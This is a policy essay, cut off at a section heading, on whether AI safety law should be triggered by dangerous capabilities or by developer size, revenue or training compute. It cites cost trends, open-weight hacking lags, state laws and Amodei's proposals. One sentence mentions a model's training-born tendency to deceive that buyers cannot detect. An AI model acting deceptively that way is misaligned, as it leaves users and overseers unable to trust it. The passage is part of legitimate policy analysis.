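# Regulating dangerous AI capabilities wherever they appear, or regulating the leading developers

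## Two ways to choose who is regulated, and why falling costs matter

Governments use AI safety law to lower the chance that general-purpose AI models cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Such a law can regulate frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the most capable level. Or it can regulate any model with a dangerous capability, no matter who built the model or what it cost. While a dangerous capability is new, both designs cover much the same firms, because new capabilities tend to appear first in the most expensive models. The designs later cover different groups because training a leading model costs more every year, while any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach. A capability rule that covers a handful of companies today may therefore later cover hundreds of developers, users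 and hosts (platforms that store and distribute other people's models).

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that legislators broadly agree on firms' duties, such as assessing a model's dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks, but differ on what the rules should govern.

### The four parts of a rule

Either kind of rule has a trigger, which is the fact that brings someone under the rule. Whoever meets the trigger is the duty-holder, and what they must then do is the duty. An enforcer checks whether they comply and can punish them if they don't.

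One possible duty is to test a model before release to see whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. An entity-based rule would impose this duty on companies with a certain feature, such as revenue above $1 billion a year (an invented figure). Those companies would have to test every model they release, including the weak ones. The enforcer could identify these companies from their accounts, and the list would be short.

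Under a capability trigger, the same duty might begin when a model scores above a set threshold on a test of laboratory know-how. The duty would then fall on whoever trained or altered the model, which could be a large company, a university group or one person with a rented server. The enforcer would first have to find them. Because the trigger is itself a test result, somebody would also have to run a cheap screening test on many models to learn which ones need the full test.

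The two triggers can lead to different results for a real model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 for anyone to download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, judged it probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, and found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, so a billion-dollar revenue trigger would not cover the company. A capability trigger would cover it if the model passed the threshold, but CAISI's biology test could not establish whether it did, because the test scored the model's willingness to answer and the detail of its answers, not their accuracy.

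Both designs differ from use rules, which cover what somebody does with a model, such as screening job applicants. Duties under use rules commonly fall on the deployer, the person or organisation using the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the key debate as one between regulating models and regulating uses, and reject both in favour of covering large developers. A capability trigger is a way of regulating models, since it covers a model that can help with a weapon before anyone has used it for that purpose. Use rules are still useful because, as Toner and Fist point out in a summary of expert workshops on frontier regulation, harms such as algorithmic discrimination and disinformation do not come mainly from the most advanced systems.

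### Compute, and ways of building on a finished model

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that a developer's chips perform while producing a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and the figure is a running total, like the distance on a car's odometer. Chip makers quote speeds in operations *per second* under almost the same abbreviation, which causes endless confusion. Ten thousand chips that each manage 4×10^14 operations a second, running for 100 days, perform about 3.5×10^25 FLOP. That is a little more than OpenAI's GPT-4 took in 2023. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took roughly 5×10^26 by Epoch AI's estimate, over twenty times as much. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks such figures.)

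Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. Chinese labs have been fine-tuning their models to do better at cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Distillation means training one model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. A regulator that counts only the student's training compute would miss most of the compute behind its abilities.

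Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses when it runs. Developers can often get better answers by using more of it, for instance by letting the model reason for longer before it replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why the amount of compute used in the first, text-prediction stage of training has become a poorer guide to capability. The other reason is the growth of reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

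An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download, run and alter the model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) stresses that the developer cannot recall the copies. People can make derived models by fine-tuning, distilling, compressing or merging the original.

### Frontier costs rise while the cost of a fixed capability falls

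Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, added up hardware, energy and staff costs for the most compute-intensive models and found that the cost of a training run had grown 2.4× a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0× to 2.9×). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a figure of 3.5× a year as of November 2026. The same dashboard shows that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 and that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, which together imply that costs grow about 3.4× a year. Total spending has grown even faster at some companies. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this spending covers more than training runs.

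As the cost of training a model to a given level falls, more developers can build one, and as the cost of running it falls, more people can afford to use it at scale.

To estimate how fast the compute needed for training falls, researchers usually pick a capability level, record the least compute any model had needed to reach it by each date, and fit a line. The best guess in Epoch AI's post on software progress is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though the post calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Published estimates range from about 1.1× to 300× a year because each line is based on a few models and developers often keep their compute secret. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, applies the same method to a different capability index and estimates 60×.

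Costs may not fall as much for small developers. Part of the decline comes from distillation, which requires a stronger model to exist already. Some of the rest appears only at scale. In one set of experiments discussed in the Epoch AI post, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3× as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26× as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP.

Running costs are easier to observe. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates this cost by multiplying archived prices by the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) that each model used on the benchmark. The evidence is strongest for a set of hard science questions, with 138 price points from 93 models, and much weaker for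 software engineering, with 21. The decline also varied with difficulty, from 1.7× a year in the lowest band of science scores to 31× in the highest. Over the same period, the cost of running the latest frontier model rose 3× to 18× a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer.

Epoch AI earlier reported larger declines, of 9× to 900× a year depending on the milestone, but it tracked the price per token, which is a poor measure of cost for a reasoning model that uses far more tokens per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this flaw and estimates a decline of very roughly 5× to 10× a year. In its example, scoring about 27% on a hard mathematics benchmark took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell by around 3× in eight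 months. The post adds that the decline may slow, since very small models probably cannot hold strong general abilities, however well they are distilled.

There is a theoretical case for expecting cheap models to close in on expensive ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a standard scaling law in which a model's prediction error L falls with training compute C:

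L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the error above the floor of 1.7, so the absolute gains keep shrinking. The paper then compares a developer whose investment grows 3.57× a year with one that spends $1,000 a year indefinitely. For both, chips improve 1.4× a year and algorithms 2.8×. The gap between the developers widens at first, peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was a leading budget, and then narrows. With an older estimate of the exponent, the peak comes at about ten years. However, the scaling law describes how well models predict a fixed body of human text, and the paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning and synthetic data could give frontier models skills beyond that text. Its data on models of a fixed size were inconclusive.

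### How long capabilities take to spread

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and reaching cheap or open-weight models. Evaluators measure it by finding the older closed model that an open-weight model now matches and counting the months between their releases.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice work to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. On these, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The second was a simulated corporate network that a model had to attack in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take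 a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it draws on fewer simulations than there are short tasks. When a run stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI declines to predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

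CAISI tested the same model on its own servers and combined many benchmarks using a statistical method that weighs each task by its difficulty. It found a lag of four months on cyber and six months overall. Two governments got similar results using different methods, which gives some confidence in the estimates. But when the frontier is moving fast, even a short lag can mean a wide gap in ability. On a benchmark of building working exploits for browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

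Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models in general capability by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the day's best open-weight model on Epoch AI's composite index. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher. Epoch AI thinks this method may understate the true gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and closed labs hold back some of their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

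It is also unclear whether the gap in hacking skills is still closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the gap was six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor model, on a separate cyber index. About half a year seems a fair working figure for cyber, though the true gap could well be shorter or longer. It also takes little time after that for similar performance to reach ordinary equipment. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

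### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Every trigger is somewhat over-inclusive, covering models that pose little danger, and somewhat under-inclusive, missing models that pose a lot. Brundage and colleagues observe that people differ in which error they will tolerate, and that lawmakers often accept imperfect proxies such as compute or revenue because these are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Falling costs make both errors grow if the trigger is not updated.

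Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a worrying capability first appears in a model that took 10^27. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, another developer can reproduce that capability at the threshold after one year. At 2× a year it takes a little over three years, and at 50× about seven months. Because estimates of software progress are uncertain, so is how long the law will cover every model with that capability. Meanwhile, frontier runs grow 5× a year, so a threshold that only the largest run crosses today will be a twenty-fifth of the largest run in two years, and many unremarkable models will exceed it. A fixed threshold can therefore be under-inclusive and over-inclusive at the same time.

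Revenue and spending triggers keep the number of regulated companies small, but they also cover harmless models from rich firms. Their larger weakness is that they miss developers of dangerous models who fall below the thresholds. This gets worse as companies the size of Z.ai reach capabilities that once required a very large company's budget.

Drafters can instead use a line that moves with the state of the art. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier". It can mean models at the current cutting edge, or any model above a fixed level of risk, which in time includes models far behind the state of the art. They think the first meaning is more workable for regulation. Brundage and colleagues likewise define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The leading open-weight models lag by around half a year, so they fall inside that window. But a model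 drops out once it is more than a year behind, even though it is still as dangerous as it was before. A specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, might never enter the window if it does badly on general benchmarks.

A capability trigger applies to anyone whose model has the dangerous capability, so it covers more people as costs fall. If a model costs $100 million to train, the 10× guess for software and 1.49× for chips together imply that the cost of matching it falls about 15× a year, to some $30,000 after three years. With the low-end guess of 2× for software, it would still cost nearly $4 million, which many start-ups could raise. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available to download, nobody needs to train one from scratch.

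Whether that growth is over-inclusion depends on how long the danger lasts. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. If defenders use that time well, a hacking skill that is alarming one year may pose little threat by the time hundreds of developers have it, and a rule still triggered by that skill would burden those developers for little benefit. Help with making pathogens probably stays dangerous for longer, because the human immune system can't be patched like software.

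## Rules that apply to the largest developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI law to cover large developers, identified by a feature of the company such as its research spending. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies. Some of their premises support regulating companies but don't support using size to decide which ones.

### The case for regulating companies

A law that regulates models has to define where one model ends and the next begins, which is hard because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models. They also add software around a model, known as scaffolding, which can give it new abilities without further training. If the law treated every small change as a new model, developers would face constant paperwork. Counting only large changes would require a general test of what is large, which is hard to write because the techniques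 that matter keep changing. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which got better answers by reasoning for longer before it replied. A few months later, the smaller o3-mini matched it in mathematics and coding.

Under their alternative, a covered developer would report at fixed intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any model it was training, storing or running. It would also report between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase capability greatly, whether or not anyone called the result a new model. Somebody would still have to judge which gains are large enough to report, but a mistake there would delay a report, while a mistake in defining a covered model can leave the developer outside the law altogether.

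Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation. Such capabilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about how to measure several of them. If finding such a capability brought a developer under the law, the developer would have a reason not to look for it. This objection is strong when only the developer can run the tests, but weaker once a model is public and a government body such as CAISI can test it. In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators might reasonably cover any developer whose system clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, if they draft the rule cautiously.

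Other risks come from a company's conduct. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such failures. It might also use an unreleased model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets. In another example, a company has a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. Each might pass a safety test on its own, but the two could be dangerous together.

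Ball and Ramakrishnan compare regulating the largest AI developers with regulating banks. A drugmaker's actions don't usually make a pill riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. So American regulators approve drugs individually and oversee many financial firms as institutions.

These examples are good reasons to impose duties on the whole company, but they don't show that a company's size should decide whether the law applies to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise this, and describe a possible law that covers any developer with one model above 10^26 FLOP and regulates all of that developer's risky activities. A capability trigger could work the same way. If one model passed a threshold on a biology test, the law could cover its developer's security and staff vetting.

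The main arguments for a size trigger are that models are hard to define and that regulators have limited attention. Few officials understand how companies build frontier models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to remain true even with ample funding. A law that covers more developers every year would spread those officials across firms that pose little risk. It would also burden start-ups and so favour large companies.

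They make a similar complaint about rules on how AI is used. A business that buys an AI system usually can't detect a tendency to deceive that arose in training, and rules on use apply to many businesses. Texas legislators considered one such bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to work, credit or other services. An employer could arguably have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because algorithms influence who sees the advertisement.

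### A $1 billion trigger, and companies that split themselves up

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a new company can come under the law before it finishes its first large training run. Covered research means work on models intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to typical human thinking. A company that spent $2 billion on a model that only designs proteins would probably be outside the definition, even if the model could help design a pathogen.

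They offer the figure as an illustration and expect legislators to update a company-based trigger much less often than a model-based one. That is doubtful for any trigger set in dollars, because the leading companies' budgets change even though the companies themselves may stay the same for years. Anthropic now spends far more on compute in one quarter than it did in all of 2023. A $1 billion threshold might have missed it in 2023, when it was already a frontier developer, and will cover more companies well behind the leaders as AI budgets grow. A threshold defined as a share of the largest developer's spending would keep pace with budgets better, but a company would need to know a competitor's budget to work out its own obligations.

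A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. They can disregard a sham company and hold its owners responsible, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, labour law can treat several firms as one employer, and banking regulators look at who controls a firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such methods would work especially well in AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that an evasive reorganisation would be obvious.

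That answer is convincing for a company that splits itself up, but less so when the companies really are separate. One firm might train a general model and license it to an independent firm that trains it further, with neither spending $1 billion. A cloud provider might supply a laboratory with computing in return for a minority stake, and the law would then have to specify whose spending the computing counted as. Tests of common control wouldn't settle either case, because nobody controls both firms.

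### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A *large* frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner, so a developer can't get under the threshold by moving sales to a sister company. SB 53 is thus a hybrid in which training compute determines whether the act covers a company at all, and revenue determines how much a covered company must do.

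Smaller frontier developers still have several duties:

- When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a short report on matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
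- They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.
- They may not retaliate against employees who report such dangers.

Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must include summaries of their risk assessments in their release reports, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. The act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so the state has much less power to make smaller developers publish their reports.

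The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and it included a clause on distilled models. The amendment of March 2026 dropped both and adopted California's structure, which places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. It also put oversight in a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. That choice fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison fairly well.

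Sources give different start dates for the RAISE Act because the amendment changed the date. The original text would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed it in December 2025. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's later bill, SB 315, adds third-party audits. It was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with a federal proposal, but by October, John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, described it as law. California requires a large developer to disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to use any. An audit requirement lets someone outside the company check whether it follows its published framework.

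Bailey finds that the three laws all emphasize transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus. Light duties also weaken one argument for a narrow trigger. If the law requires only a short report and notice of serious incidents from a small developer, covering a few dozen more developers takes little time. Audits cost more, so it makes more sense to reserve them for large companies.

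### The federal draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft to get comments before formally introducing a bill (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft would require frontier developers to report to the government and undergo third-party audits, and it includes whistleblower protection and possible civil penalties (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *US Federal*).

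Like the state laws, the draft separates frontier developers from large frontier developers. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft sets a revenue threshold even for the lower tier, frontier developers, which the state laws do not. A company that trained a very large model and earned little from it could therefore have duties in California but none under the federal act.

For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If that clause displaced SB 53, such a company could lose its state duties as well. Supporters of national rules argue that companies shouldn't face different rules in each state. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares the state rules to the many tolls on ships using the medieval Rhine. A federal law could remove that problem and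 still keep a lower tier based on compute alone, so the case for uniformity doesn't justify exempting developers with low revenue.

The draft doesn't fully avoid the problem of defining a model, either. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft defines "frontier model" and "material modification". Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to make these kinds of boundaries irrelevant.

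### A well-funded laboratory with no sales

Revenue, research spending and compute spending can give very different answers about whether a new company counts as a large developer. Suppose an independent laboratory raises several billion dollars from investors and sells nothing for two years. (Safe Superintelligence, founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product.) In its second year, the laboratory trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and uses it only to speed up its own research.

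The table applies three triggers to this laboratory, using invented budgets. California's revenue trigger is more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's research trigger is more than $1 billion spent in the previous year or planned for the current one. The compute-spending trigger uses the same amount and years but counts only spending on computing.

| Year | AI research spending | Part spent on compute | Revenue | Triggers met |
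|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion | None | None |
| 2 | $1.2 billion | $0.7 billion | None | Research spending |
| 3 | $2 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.2 billion | Research and compute spending |
| 4 | $3 billion | $2 billion | $0.7 billion | Research and compute spending |
| 5 | $4 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.5 billion | All three |

The research trigger covers the laboratory three years before the revenue trigger does. In California, the laboratory would join the lower tier as soon as it began the large training run in year 2. It would then have to report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. But it would not need a release report, because it hasn't released anything, and it would not need a safety framework or summaries of internal risks until year 5. During those years it could be using one of the world's most capable models with little outside scrutiny. Revenue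 is therefore a poor trigger for rules meant to address theft, sabotage and internal use, the risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan give as reasons to regulate companies.

New York's original trigger of $100 million in compute spending would have covered the laboratory in year 2, assuming most of its compute bill was for the large model. The March 2026 amendment removed that advantage.

Revenue is a practical measure because companies already record it for tax authorities and investors. Measuring research spending requires deciding how to count an engineer who works on both a language model and a search engine, or a data centre that trains models at night and serves customers by day. Compute spending is narrower and easier to check against cloud bills, but a company that owns its chips has to spread their cost over several years, and the method it chooses could put it above or below the threshold.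 Compute spending also excludes money spent on researchers and data, which may matter more if better algorithms reduce the need for computing.

A law could avoid the worst gaps by covering any developer that meets either a revenue test or a spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such combinations. An either-or test would cover our laboratory in year 2 and still cover an established company that cut its research budget but kept selling a powerful model.

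### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed much more demanding duties in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI.

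Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that under the outline, frontier AI companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run. All frontier AI companies would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have. These rules would probably apply to the laboratory with no sales, since they cover training and internal use. The number of other developers covered would depend on how a statute defined "frontier".

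Capability also matters in the outline. In the newsletter post *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) explains that Amodei had considered two ways of slowing the frontier. One was to limit the compute used for research, and the other, which he now prefers, was to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh observes that this, together with the power to stop training, comes close to requiring a licence to train. A frontier company would then have to stop based on what its model can do, while the law might not cover a smaller company with an equally capable model.

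Amodei argues that the rules should be compulsory because one company's defection could put the public at risk even if most others behave safely. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary commitments, but also against setting the threshold for regulation too high, because a company just below it could behave unsafely too. For Chinese developers, Amodei relies on other measures, including chip export controls, better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation. These may delay a competitor, but they impose no safety duties on it.

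David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which draws on VandeHei and Allen's column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Regulatory capture means that a law or agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate, often by keeping out their competitors. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly, but VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day.

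Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about an earlier draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its 10^25 FLOP threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the ten-thousand-chip cluster described earlier could reach it in about a month.

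This objection is right about the threshold. Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups, so a fixed compute threshold that covers more start-ups each year could protect incumbents. A high company-based threshold answers much of the objection, because the companies asking for the rules would then be the ones paying for them. It can still discourage a growing company from crossing the threshold, since the requirements for embedded evaluators and audits would all take effect at once.

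Safety advocates suspected self-interest of a different kind. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the October draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and feared that it would block stronger regulation later. Hashim also argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. A high threshold does not prevent this form of capture, because a law that applies only to the largest companies can still suit them if its duties are weak and it blocks stricter ones. The November outline is less open to that criticism, since it would give the government power to stop training runs, and Parekh reports that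 Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

### Dangerous models from smaller developers

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, raised the main objection to size triggers in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill based on training compute and cost. In his veto message, he warned that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions.

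A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue. His objection to the trigger applies at least as strongly to the law he signed. The main change was in the duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how state bills after SB 1047 moved from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy. Lighter duties reduce the burden of covering a harmless model by mistake, but they don't help when the law misses a dangerous one.

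The evidence for Newsom's warning is better now than it was in 2024. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the threshold for California's and New York's heavier duties, yet in AISI's tests its GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best closed models at hacking. Because GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose model, it supports Newsom's point about smaller developers more than his point about specialised models.

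Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest developers may not be adequate if highly dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for those other models. A second company-based law could cover the firms with these capabilities if their number were manageable, but they doubt that it would stay manageable for long. Governments could also restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but that would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

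They still think rules for the largest developers would be necessary in such a world, because new dangers would continue to appear first in the most advanced systems and somebody would need to study them there. This argument is persuasive but incomplete. Reports from frontier developers could warn defenders in the six months or so before a hacking skill reaches open-weight models. But a warning is useful only if people act on it, and rules for the largest developers place no duty on the smaller developer who releases a model with that skill six months later.

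For that situation, Ball and Ramakrishnan most firmly support a very large investment in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that frontier developers can't be expected to do it alone. Better defences work no matter who built the attacking model. But hospitals, water companies and other operators would have to pay for much of that work or get public money for it, and a law that applies only to AI developers neither requires these operators to do the work nor funds it.

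## Training-compute thresholds and how many models they come to cover

Training compute measures a model, whereas revenue and research spending measure a company. California and New York both use training compute to decide which developers their laws cover at all. Both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A compute threshold covers even a laboratory with no sales as soon as it starts a large enough training run. Its weakness is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

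### Why legislators chose compute

Under the scaling law described earlier, more compute lowers a model's prediction error. Lower error tends to bring more capability, which tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler (2024) accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* that none of these links is perfect, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still prefer it to the alternatives, mostly for practical reasons.

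One reason to use training compute as a threshold is that companies can estimate it before training begins. Chips cost so much that companies plan large training runs carefully and know roughly how much compute each will take. A regulator can therefore require good security during training, before there is a finished model to test.

Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable, but using less compute with the same training methods produces a weaker model, which a regulator has less reason to cover. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

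Finally, a compute threshold spares small organisations, at least at first. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $70 million, and for a 10^25 FLOP run about $7 million. Their estimates assume a low price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 and exclude the cost of staff and experiments.

### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

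training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold and well below California's. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP with a model of the same size.

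Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, as in the earlier ten-thousand-chip example. But real training runs never reach the chips' full speed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes they reach 20% to 60% of it, so a regulator who knew only the chips and the dates could be wrong by a factor of three.

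Outsiders often have neither set of facts. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. A developer with complete records can therefore measure compute easily, but an agency trying to find a developer who hasn't reported will have much more difficulty.

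Researchers and lawmakers also disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting every version would be a nuisance. California and New York nevertheless count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amended RAISE Act, this later work could push a model over the threshold even if the original training run did not. The states' approach now looks better, because reinforcement learning has grown so much since 2024. But it requires developers to keep a running total,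 and they may cross the threshold months after releasing a model.

### The same capability three years later

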